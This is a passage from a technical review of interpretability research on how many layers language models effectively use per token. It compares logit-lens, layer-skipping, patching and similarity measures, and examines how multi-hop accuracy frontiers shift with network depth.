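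### Reading predictions from middle layers

Researchers can use the logit lens to get a prediction from every layer and compare it with the final one. In Llama 3.1 70B, these predictions began to approach the final prediction at about the same layer where the updates became smaller. This fits the idea that the second half of the network refines a prediction.

Hu and colleagues used such patterns to define three measures of effective depth. The first is the layer where the average cosine similarity changes from negative to positive. The second is the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens prediction and the final prediction falls below half its maximum. The third is the layer where the overlap between the five most likely tokens in the two predictions first exceeds 0.3.

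They used these measures to test whether training on long chains of thought makes a model use more layers per token. They compared Qwen2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek trained on long solutions written by its reasoning model R1. The table shows the results for problems from AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics contest, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | Layers | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
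|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original | 28 | 16 | 23 | 23 |
| 1.5B, R1 version | 28 | 17 | 24 | 24 |
| 7B, original | 28 | 16 | 23 | 24 |
| 7B, R1 version | 28 | 16 | 24 | 24 |
| 14B, original | 48 | 30 | 42 | 45 |
| 14B, R1 version | 48 | 30 | 41 | 44 |
| 32B, original | 64 | 46 | 59 | 60 |
| 32B, R1 version | 64 | 46 | 57 | 58 |

The training moved each measure by at most two layers. Hu and colleagues conclude that R1-style models reason better because they write more, not because they compute more deeply per token. This is plausible because every written token lengthens the longest path. But the measures only show at which layer the network's behaviour changes. After training, the layers before that point could form a longer chain even if the change still happens at the same layer.

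Hu and colleagues also report that effective depth stays at a stable share of total layers as models grow, but the evidence is mixed. For the original models in the table, the share under the cosine measure rises from 61% at 28 layers to 65% at 48 and 73% at 64. For the versions trained to follow instructions, the share is between 65% and 71%, with no clear trend. The four model sizes also cover only three depths.

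The KL measure can be erratic. For the 1.5B R1 version, it gives layer 20 on everyday sentence completions, layer 24 on AIME problems and layer 1 on GSM8K. The model is very unlikely to need almost no depth for grade-school mathematics, especially as the other two measures give layers 16 and 23.

The logit lens can also mislead in two ways. A network may have computed the answer in a form that the output step cannot yet read, so the lens detects it too late. Or an intermediate result may be readable even though the network never uses it, as seemed to happen in the no-feedback control of Aswal and colleagues.

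### Skipping a layer and watching later ones

To find out whether layers build on each other, Csordás and colleagues ran the same text through the model twice and skipped one layer in the second run. They then measured how much each later layer's update changed, relative to its original size. A value of 0 means the later layer added the same vector as before, and a value of 1 means the change was as large as the original update. They took the maximum over tokens and prompts so that rare dependences would still count.

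The layers in the second half affected the prediction but had little effect on one another. A second version of the test skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, apart from a few at the very top. The late layers therefore don't seem to produce intermediate results that later tokens use.

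Some decline would occur in any transformer, because a result from layer 60 can reach later tokens only through layers 61 to 80, while a result from layer 10 can reach them through layers 11 to 80. This would explain a gradual decline, but not a sharp drop in the middle. Both runs read the same text, so the test also misses any effect a late layer has by changing which token the model writes. In a chain of thought, that token affects everything that follows.

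The pattern is common but not universal. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently of one another until about layer 40, after which all their results appeared to matter. One layer seemed to combine results from many earlier ones. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied the test to models of protein sequences. In most of them, skipping later layers had only a minor effect on the remaining computation. In ESM3, however, skipping layers in the first half also had relatively little effect.

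Skipping a layer can also make later layers behave differently than they would in a normal run. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a language model with 7 billion parameters factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer, which partly made up for the loss.

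Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they removed individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They define

self-repair = (change in the correct token's score) − (change in the head's direct contribution).

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for the other 0.3. This self-repair occurred in several model families on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final normalization, because removing a head tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, and normalization then scales up what remains.

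Self-repair can distort the skipping test in two ways. The answer may hardly change even though the network relied on the skipped layer in the normal run, so the test understates how much that layer matters. Also, when a later layer compensates for the skipped one, its update changes. The test counts this change as an effect of the skipped layer on the later one, although the later layer may not play this role in the normal run.

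### Do harder questions use more layers?

Csordás and colleagues expected a network that solves problems step by step to use later layers more on harder problems. They tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

d = (sum over layers of l × e(l)) / (sum over layers of e(l)).

Here l is the layer number and e(l) measures how strongly skipping that layer affects later tokens. The experiment used 20 questions for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 20 for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop factual questions. The score did not rise with difficulty or number of hops.

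But the score is not very sensitive. If layers 1 to 40 are equally important and the rest do not matter, the score is 20.5. A harder question that requires four more layers raises the score only to 22.5, and one that makes all 40 layers twice as important does not change it. A difficult mathematics problem may also require unusual knowledge instead of a longer chain of steps, and a model can spread a long chain over many written tokens.

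Csordás and colleagues also tested when a model stops needing each part of a question. They replaced the state of one token at one layer with an average state. If the answer changed, the network still needed something stored at that position. In an arithmetic example with Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens remained important until about the middle of the network, and the numbers for later steps did not stay important longer than the others. Csordás and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not combine intermediate results.

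This conclusion does not follow if the model combines numbers in pairs. A network that adds eight numbers this way uses all of them in the first of its three rounds, so the last number need not stay important for longer than the first. Doubling the length of the problem adds only one round, which would be easy to miss among 80 layers.

Training can affect whether later steps of a calculation use deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, and in the four examples they examined, later steps did use deeper layers. The effect was stronger in a model that reuses its layers, and stronger still when that model was not trained to predict the text of the questions.

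Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same data also seemed to increase the depth it used considerably, as measured by pooling the effects of skipping layers. But in individual examples, the change was mostly in the last one or two tokens before the answer, and the model still seemed to use the other tokens in parallel. A pooled measure can therefore rise even when the model isn't using a longer chain of serial steps.

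Hu and colleagues also found no consistent increase with difficulty. For the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-32B, the cosine measure gave layer 43 on everyday sentence completions, layer 46 on GSM8K and layer 43 on AIME.

### Matching a shallow model to a deep one

If a deeper model performs new kinds of computation, its internal states should be hard to predict from those of a shallower one. Csordás and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller model's. This required 1,344 maps and about 80 days of GPU time.

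Layers at the same relative depth in the two models matched best. For example, the middle of the smaller model matched the middle of the larger one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more likely to be spreading the same computation over more layers than performing an entirely new one.

The test might miss a new computation whose result takes up only a small part of the state. Suppose a map has a relative error of 50%, and the larger model then adds a result that the smaller one never computes. If this result accounts for 1% of the state's squared length and the map misses it completely, the error rises only to about 51%, even though the result could decide the answer to a difficult question. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge.

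### Why a low score need not mean few layers

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measure how similar a network's states are at different layers. They average the token states of each passage into one vector per layer and compare layers with CKA, a similarity measure that ranges from 0 to 1. If ρ(k) is the average similarity between states that are k layers apart in a network of L layers, the effective depth is

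D = L / (1 + 2 × sum over k from 1 to L − 1 of (1 − k/L) × ρ(k)).

If all the states are unrelated, every ρ(k) is 0 and D equals L. If they are all the same, D equals 1.

A residual stream keeps D low even if every layer does something new. Suppose each layer adds an update of the same size that is unrelated to the others. The states after l and m layers then share the first l updates, and their similarity is l/m. After 30 and 32 layers, it is 0.94. The formula then gives D = 2L/(L + 1), which is 1.94 for a 32-layer network and stays below 2 at any depth.

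Gahtan and colleagues measured 16 language models on 10,000 passages each. The models with at least 7 billion parameters scored between 1.15 and 2.30, although they had 32 to 64 layers. Gahtan and colleagues warn against concluding from these scores that the models use only one or two layers. The informative quantity is the difference between a model's score and the reference value 2L/(L + 1). Fifteen of the 16 models scored below that value.

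They used several controls to find out why the models fell below the reference value. In many models, the first token has an unusually large state that could dominate the averages, but when they rescaled every token's state to the same length, all 16 models were below the reference value. Differences in update size did not explain the gap either, but the similarity between updates largely did. Layers tend to add related vectors, which could mean that they repeat each other's work or build on it.

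The score depends little on what a network has learned. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 1.5 after training and 1.1 with random weights, while OLMo-2-13B scored nearly the same in both cases. Among five Qwen3.5 models, those with lower scores relative to their number of layers did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Those models were also larger, so the lower scores probably did not cause their better results, but they clearly were not a sign of poor reasoning.

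### Family stories with up to ten links

Curth and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on family stories with 2 to 10 links, and reached a different conclusion from Csordás, Hu and their colleagues. Each answer was one token long, so the model produced it in a single forward pass.

The logit lens showed family words becoming the likely completions about two-thirds of the way through the network. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most of the smaller models did not show this difference, but they also answered poorly.

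Curth and colleagues then used activation patching to trace how information moves between tokens. In stories with one changed relation, they restored one internal state from the original story and measured the result as

recovery = (g(patched) − g(changed)) / (g(original) − g(changed)),

where g is the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one. If g is 2 in the original story, −2 in the changed story and 1 after patching, the recovery is 75%.

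If restoring the changed word's state at layer 10 brings back the original answer, the information about that word has not yet moved elsewhere in the network. If restoring the final token's state at layer 25 brings it back, that state already contains all the information about the changed word that the answer depends on. The information moves between these layers. Restoring states gives better evidence than the logit lens that the network uses the information, because changing the state changes the answer.

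The analysis used up to 30 stories per setting. In most pretrained models, information left the changed word earlier when the story was longer. It also reached the final token earlier on average, which leaves more layers to work out the answer. But this second pattern did not appear in stories with a greater variety of relations. Curth and colleagues therefore say there is limited evidence that pretrained models adapt their depth.

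The evidence was clearer after GPT-2 and Pythia models were fine-tuned on 1,000 stories. When fine-tuning updated all the parameters, the models spread the mixing of information over much more of the network, and answers to longer stories became readable at later layers. But these models lost their general ability to model language and did worse on stories with 11 to 15 links. Models fine-tuned with LoRA, which makes smaller adjustments and was applied only to attention, kept both abilities. They also used more layers to mix information in longer stories, but the answers became readable at about the same depth for every length.

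The network may use more layers for a longer story because there is more text to search, rather than because it follows a longer chain of relations. Adding irrelevant sentences to a two-link story until it is as long as a ten-link one would test this explanation. The stories in the main patching analysis also contained only siblings before the change, so the network could handle ten links without ten dependent steps.

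### Why the studies disagree

Curth and colleagues suggest that earlier work missed adaptive depth because its measures averaged over many tokens. If one token in a 100-token solution requires ten extra layers, the average rises by only a tenth of a layer. Hu and colleagues average over tokens in this way. The depth score of Csordás and colleagues uses the largest effect on any later token, but it averages over the later layers, which mixes many computations.

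The tasks also differ. The number of links in a family story measures difficulty more precisely than the step from grade-school to contest mathematics does. A harder problem can also lead a model to write more tokens in its solution instead of doing more work per token.

The measures also address different aspects of depth. Patching shows when information from one word reaches the answer position. The skipping test shows whether later layers respond to earlier ones, and the cosine measure shows where updates begin to strengthen the existing state. A model could adapt how it combines information in the first two-thirds of its layers and still use the last ones mainly to refine the prediction. The findings of Curth and colleagues are therefore consistent with the evidence that late layers do little reusable work, though they weaken the claim that models process every question to the same depth.

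### Testing the measures on known methods

A measure of used depth is easier to trust if it gives the right result for a network whose method is known. Li, Guo and Andreas come close to such a test in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). They first worked out what activation patching should show if a transformer composes permutations one at a time or in pairs, then compared these predictions with results from trained networks.

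Suppose the input is eight shuffles, and the experimenter changes the first one. The original answer returns if the experimenter restores the states at enough positions, counting from the start of the sequence. The number required depends on the method and the layer:

| Layers completed | Positions to restore, one at a time | Positions to restore, in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
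| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |

In the pairwise method, the last position holds shuffles 7 and 8 after one layer, shuffles 5 to 8 after two, and all eight after three. The earliest shuffles therefore reach it in the final layer. This is the opposite of finding later steps in later layers, but the network still uses a chain of dependent steps. The family-story models with all parameters fine-tuned showed a similar order, with the last relation reaching the answer first and the first relation reaching it last.

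Li and colleagues trained language models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects, mostly using a Pythia model with 12 layers. The number of positions to restore grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected from the pairwise method. Some networks also computed early on whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then worked out the rest in pairs. Networks that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different methods.

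The measurements showed no sign of step-by-step composition, but a 12-layer network could not have composed 100 permutations one at a time anyway. The result for permutations of three objects is more informative. A transformer can solve that task at any sequence length with two stages of counting, but the trained networks seemed to use a method whose depth grows with the length of the sequence. They apparently used more depth than the task requires.

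Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the current arrangement from each layer. The probes succeeded on exponentially longer sequences at deeper layers, which again fits the pairwise method. A probe shows only that the information is present, so its result is stronger evidence when patching agrees with it. Even together, the two tests don't prove that a network uses the predicted method, because another method could produce the same results.

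The other measures need similar tests, and three kinds of network could serve as references. As sequences get longer, a valid measure of used depth should rise in proportion to their length for the looped automaton networks of Zhou and colleagues, which take about one dependent step per loop. It should rise with the logarithm of the length for a network that composes permutations in pairs, and stay constant for one that computes parity by counting. It should also stay the same when an experimenter adds layers that only average out errors.

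## Does accuracy fail where the available steps run out?

If a network has too few steps for a task, it should fail on long chains before short ones, and adding layers should let it handle longer chains. To test this, researchers can train networks with different numbers of layers, evaluate each one on questions with different numbers of hops, and arrange the scores in a grid. The boundary between success and failure in this grid is called the frontier.

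### Gains on short and long chains

Suppose a shallow and a deep network both answer questions with two and eight hops. These numbers are invented:

| | Two hops | Eight hops |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow network | 90% | 40% |
| Deep network | 94% | 80% |
| Gain | 4 points | 40 points |

The extra layers help ten times as much on the long chains as on the short ones. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of adding layers depends on the number of hops. If the deep network were better in general, we would expect a more even improvement across chain lengths.

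But the shallow network already scores 90% on two hops, so no network could gain more than 10 points there. To allow for this ceiling, we can convert each accuracy a to log-odds, ln(a/(1 − a)), which have no upper limit. With the deep network, the odds of a correct answer rise from 9 to 15.7 on two hops, adding 0.55 to the log-odds, and from 0.67 to 4 on eight hops, adding 1.79. The interaction is therefore not only a ceiling effect. If the deep network had added only 0.55 on eight hops, it would have scored 54% instead of 80%.

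The comparison still needs networks of matched size and scores that allow for guessing.

### A control task with little required depth

Eight-hop questions may be harder for reasons other than depth. They involve more facts, so a network that is better at finding facts would gain more on them even if it didn't compute more steps in sequence. A control task should therefore be as long and difficult as the eight-hop task but need few steps in sequence.

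Eight independent lookups would work as a control for the eight-hop question. The prompt assigns a digit to each of many names, and the control question lists eight of them and asks for the last digit of the sum of their digits. A network can look up all eight digits at once and add them in pairs over three rounds. It needs every digit, because if one is missing, all ten answers are still possible. The eight-hop question should also have ten possible answers, so that guessing scores 10% on both.

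To match the difficulty, the experimenter can add irrelevant names to the control prompt until the shallow network scores 40% on this task too. If the deep network then scores 80% on eight hops but only 45% on the control, the extra steps are a good explanation for the gain. If it scores 80% on both, the result counts against that explanation, because the extra layers help just as much when no long chain is needed.

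### Frontiers in trained networks

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, tested a small grid of hop counts and layer counts. They invented 250 people and ten relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor", and trained transformers from scratch on all the single facts and on questions that combine them, such as "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?" The test used new combinations, each with 50 possible answers, so random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The table shows accuracy in percent.

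| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

Accuracy first exceeds 90% at three layers for two-hop questions, four layers for three hops and five layers for four hops, so each additional layer allows one more hop at that accuracy. The third layer raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 4.0 on two-hop questions and 0.6 on four-hop questions, while the fourth raises them by 0.3 on two-hop questions and 2.1 on four-hop questions. This reversal could not occur if each layer raised the log-odds equally for all questions.

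Yao and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary, and it doesn't isolate depth, because each layer also adds about 7 million parameters. The training sets also differed in size, with 4,000 questions for two hops, 20,000 for three and 80,000 for four. This may be why two-layer networks did better on four hops than on three.

Activation patching gives better evidence of a serial chain. In a 12-layer network trained on four-hop questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the final token's state with one from a question that differed in one person along the chain. Changing the first person had the largest effect at layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly at layers 2 and 3, and changing the third or fourth mattered at later layers.

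They also prove that, if the attention pattern does not depend on the starting person, the number of layers must eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops. But for a network of this width with 16-bit numbers, the bound requires more than one layer only beyond about 1.2 million hops, so it can't explain why four hops took five layers.

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, mapped where accuracy fails in networks with one to ten layers. Each string consists of alternating blocks of a's and b's, so "aaabbaab" has four blocks. After each letter, the network has to decide whether the string has reached its last block, and a string counts as correct only if every decision is right. They trained the networks on strings of 201 to 250 letters and tested them on strings of up to 400.

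Their theory covers transformers with limited precision and no position labels. It predicts that L layers can handle L + 2 blocks but no more. The table compares accuracy, in percent, at the predicted limit and one block beyond it.

| Layers | Predicted limit | Accuracy at the limit | Accuracy with one more block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 blocks | 100 | 22 |
| 2 | 4 blocks | 100 | 51 |
| 3 | 5 blocks | 100 | 37 |
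| 4 | 6 blocks | 100 | 49 |
| 5 | 7 blocks | 100 | 75 |
| 6 | 8 blocks | 95 | 66 |
| 7 | 9 blocks | 95 | 77 |
| 8 | 10 blocks | 96 | 31 |
| 9 | 11 blocks | 96 | 27 |
| 10 | 12 blocks | 62 | – |

The frontier follows the prediction closely up to nine layers. Accuracy probably stays well above zero beyond the limit because the theorem covers strings of every length, and a shallow network can still get many strings of a few hundred letters right. The ten-layer network did worse than predicted, although it should have enough layers for 12 blocks. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang suggest that width, the variety of training data and the difficulty of training deeper networks may also affect the results.

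This frontier depends on the type of network as well as the task. If the network had position labels, one layer could compare each letter with the one before it and the next could count the changes, so two layers would be enough for any number of blocks at these lengths. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang prove a similar hierarchy for transformers with position labels, using a different task.

### How far each layer moves the frontier

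A frontier that moves by one hop per layer suggests that the network follows the chain step by step. With a parallel shortcut, each layer can move the frontier much further. In the pointer-chasing networks that Sanford and colleagues trained, each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops the network could follow, up to 16 with six layers. Longer chains did need more layers, but counting one step per hop would credit the six-layer network with 16 steps.

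A shortcut can also make it less clear where the available steps run out. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* analyses how far information can travel in an idealized transformer with L layers.

According to this 2025 analysis, such a network with L layers always succeeds on chains of up to 2^(L−1) − 1 steps and always fails beyond (3^(L−1) − 1)/2. With four layers, these limits are 7 and 13 steps. Between the limits, success depends on the input, so average accuracy can decline gradually even if the network performs each step correctly.

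The experiments by Merrill and Sabharwal on permutations of five objects show how the frontier moves with depth and with width. Their fit for depth implies that every 4.8 extra layers double the solvable length, as we would expect if the networks compose permutations in pairs. This is close to the four layers per doubling in their own construction. For six-layer networks with widths w from 128 to 1,024, the longest solvable sequence n follows

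n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7.

The fits explain 93% of the variation for depth and 98% for width.

The two fits also allow a comparison between depth and size. Going from 6 to 12 layers raises the solvable length from about 23 permutations to 55 and doubles the parameters in the layers. To reach 55 permutations with six layers, the network would need a width of about 11,500 and about 500 times the parameters. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the widths tested, but it makes size alone an unlikely explanation for the gain.

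The exact slope is less certain, because Merrill and Sabharwal used the best of several training runs for each size. They trained the 24-layer network eight times but some others only three times, which gave the deepest network more chances at a good result.

### A frontier that is partly built in

An experimenter can vary a looped model's available depth without changing its parameters. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained small looped models on three tasks, then varied the number of loops and the length of the chain.

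| Task | Training range | Tested up to | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a path joins two points in a graph | 1–5 hops, 5–8 loops | 12 hops, 20 loops | Sharp, with near-perfect accuracy up to 8 hops |
| Nested Boolean expressions | Nesting depth 1–8, 4–16 loops | Depth 14, 24 loops | Gradual, with over 90% accuracy at depth 14 |
| Family relations in shuffled sentences | 2–5 links, 1–12 loops | 9 links, 20 loops | Gradual, with accuracy near chance at 9 links |

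On the graph task, the model answered questions of up to eight hops almost perfectly once it had as many loops as hops. With one loop fewer, its accuracy fell to chance, which is 50% for these yes-or-no questions.

Chen's mask partly builds in this sharp frontier. It lets each point read only from points directly linked to it, so information crosses at most one link per loop. After four loops, no information about the starting point can have reached a target five links away, whatever the model has learned. The mask also blocks the doubling shortcut, which requires points to read from distant ones. The failures with too few loops are therefore not evidence of which method the model learned, but the successes show that it learned to use the loops, even on chains longer than any in training.

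The failure at ten hops has a different cause. The model scored at chance there even with 20 loops, twice as many as it needed. A model twice as wide scored 84% on ten-hop questions, so the narrower model had not run out of steps.

A model can also leave available steps unused. Chen trained another looped model that learned when to stop. It averaged only about 4.5 loops on questions with 8 to 12 hops and about 3 on one-hop questions, and its accuracy was at chance from eight hops onward. The average only roughly indicates how far information travelled, because some points can keep passing information on after others have stopped.

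The mask makes it easy to detect guessing from cues. After one loop, a model can't determine whether a 12-hop path exists, so any accuracy above 50% must come from a statistical shortcut. When Chen trained the wider model to give the right answer after every loop instead of only the last, it scored 65% to 69% in this test. It may have learned to base its answers on the number of links in the graph. The same training reduced its accuracy on ten-hop questions to chance.

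The Boolean task has no mask. The model must evaluate expressions such as !((T&F)|(!(T|F))), where T is true, F is false, ! means "not", & means "and" and | means "or". Chen attributes the gradual frontier to the way the model represents positions, which lets one loop combine values from several levels.

Another likely reason is that nesting depth overstates the number of steps an expression needs. An expression that begins "T|" is true whatever follows, so the network can ignore everything nested inside it. Chen also trained an ordinary transformer with about six times as many parameters as the looped model. It scored 97% on expressions nested more deeply than those in training, compared with 95% for the looped model, so its fixed number of layers was no obstacle.

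### When training causes the failure

A network trained only on short chains may fail on longer ones however many layers it has. On the graph task, Chen's ordinary transformer, trained on one to five hops, scored 77% at six hops and fell to chance at eight. We can't tell from these scores alone whether it needed more layers or training on longer chains. An experimenter can separate the two by training every network on the full range of chain lengths and testing it on new questions of the same lengths. If training has to stop at short chains, the experimenter can add layers and see whether the point of failure moves. If the network still fails just beyond the longest training chain, the lack of training on longer chains is the more likely cause.

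Too little training data can produce an even more convincing false frontier. Yao and colleagues first trained a 12-layer network on 4,000 questions for each task. It scored 99.8% on two hops, 5.7% on three and 4.3% on four, as if it had run out of steps after the second hop. But five layers were enough for four hops in their grid. With 20,000 questions, the same 12-layer architecture scored 99.9% on three hops, and with 80,000 it scored 96.4% on four.

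Larger networks with 24 and 36 layers also failed on three and four hops when they had only 4,000 questions. Extra data, unlike extra layers, moved the point of failure. Yao and colleagues found that the need for data came mainly from the number of ways to combine relations. Ten relations give 100 combinations for two hops and 10,000 for four.

The order of training matters too. In a larger version of the task, with 500 people and 20 relations, the network needed two million four-hop questions to learn the task. When it was trained on two-hop and three-hop questions first, 100,000 four-hop questions were enough.

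Merrill and Sabharwal had a similar problem because their networks could not at first learn from long sequences of permutations. They started with sequences of two permutations and repeatedly doubled the length. Without this gradual training, even the deep networks would have seemed to have too few steps for the task.

### Errors that compound

Even in a network with enough layers, accuracy can fall with chain length because errors compound. If errors are independent, a success rate of p per hop gives an accuracy of pᵏ on k hops. At 95% per hop, accuracy is 90% on two hops, 66% on eight and 44% on sixteen. This decline is smooth, but in an experiment that tests only a few chain lengths, it could look like a sharp drop caused by a depth limit.

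*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) uses a per-step success probability to describe how large language models fail on long problems. Without tools, these models work token by token, so the number of layers does not determine their available depth. Accuracy on the deeper problems was 1% without tools and 88% when a model could hand the exact calculations to a program. The program both makes each step more reliable and takes over some steps, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

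Compounding can also produce an interaction between layers and hops. Suppose extra layers make each hop more reliable, raising p from 95% to 98%. Accuracy then rises by 6 percentage points on two hops and 19 on eight, although neither network has run out of steps. In log-odds, the gains are closer: 0.96 and 1.06. But the gain on 32 hops is 1.52, so measuring in log-odds does not fully remove the effect of compounding on very long chains.

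A more direct check is to estimate p from short chains and use it to predict accuracy on long ones. In the invented example at the start of this section, the shallow network's 90% on two hops implies about 95% per hop, which predicts 66% on eight hops, but it scored 40%. The deep network's 94% implies about 97% per hop and predicts 78%, close to its actual 80%. Compounding therefore accounts for the deep network's decline but leaves 26 points of the shallow network's decline unexplained. If both networks had enough practice on eight-hop questions, a lack of steps would be a plausible reason for the difference.

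The same check casts doubt on Chen's explanation that accuracy on family relations declines steadily because errors compound across links. With 12 loops, the model scored 81.7% on chains of five links. If it guesses between yes and no whenever it misses a link, it gets each link right about 91% of the time and should score 72% on nine links. But its accuracy there was close to chance, so it must have handled each link less reliably in longer chains, possibly because it had never trained on more than five links.
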